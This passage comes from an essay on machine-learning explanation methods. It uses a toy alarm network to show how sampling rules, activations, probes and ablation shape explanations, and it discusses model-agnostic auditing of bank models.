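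The alarm supports part of this view, because its weights depend on a sampling rule that a person has to choose. But once someone has chosen the rule, the alarm determines the weights, and a different observer or context cannot change them. Unit h3 has no effect on the output, whichever tool a researcher uses. It seems more accurate to say that the model determines the answer to a question that people choose.

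Morreale and colleagues also suggest that an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly converge on it. That is easier to justify if the methods reflect something in the model, and even then a shared fault can lead them to the same mistake. The paper is mainly conceptual, with an imagined interface for a music-generating system as its main example, and it doesn't test whether seeing several explanations helps people understand models better. Its advice to show several explanations, along with the settings behind each, is sensible even if one rejects its philosophy.

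### Would adding activations help?

Reading activations removes some of the dependence on sampling. When all three of the alarm's inputs are on, h1, h2 and h3 all equal 1, regardless of which other inputs are sampled. Activations and ablation together show the two routes and why the proxies disagree. A proxy gives the sensors high weights when its samples usually have the sensors on and the button off, because the sensors' route then determines most of the outputs.

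This explains how the alarm works and shows that neither ranking describes the mechanism. It doesn't repair the linear proxy, whose weights still depend on the rule.

Interpreting activations also depends on sampling. In the alarm example, the best probe for "sensor a has tripped" is right for 88% of inputs under the first sampling rule and 92% under the second, although the hidden units are the same. Sparse autoencoders depend on their training text, and ablation results depend on the replacement value.

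Some methods can use either a model's inputs or its activations. In Tan and colleagues' method, the features can be patches of an image or the feature maps inside a convolutional network. The procedure is the same for both, but the second version needs access to the network and can't explain a random forest. In general, a combined method needs all the access that any of its parts needs, so one that uses activations can't work with queries alone.

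People with full access may also need a different standard for judging explanations. An engineer who has all of a network's weights can calculate its output for any input, so no explanation could rule out a further pattern of outputs. Under the definition Günther and colleagues use, every explanation would be uninformative for this engineer, even one that revealed the alarm's two routes. Their definition measures how much an explanation helps a person predict outputs, while the engineer wants to understand how the network produces them.

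An auditor who examines several banks could use both perturbation-based and activation-based methods without claiming that the whole procedure is model-agnostic. The auditor could send the same altered applications to every bank's model to compare them fairly, even if some banks use decision trees. If a bank uses a neural network and grants access to it, the auditor could then read its activations to investigate a suspicious result.
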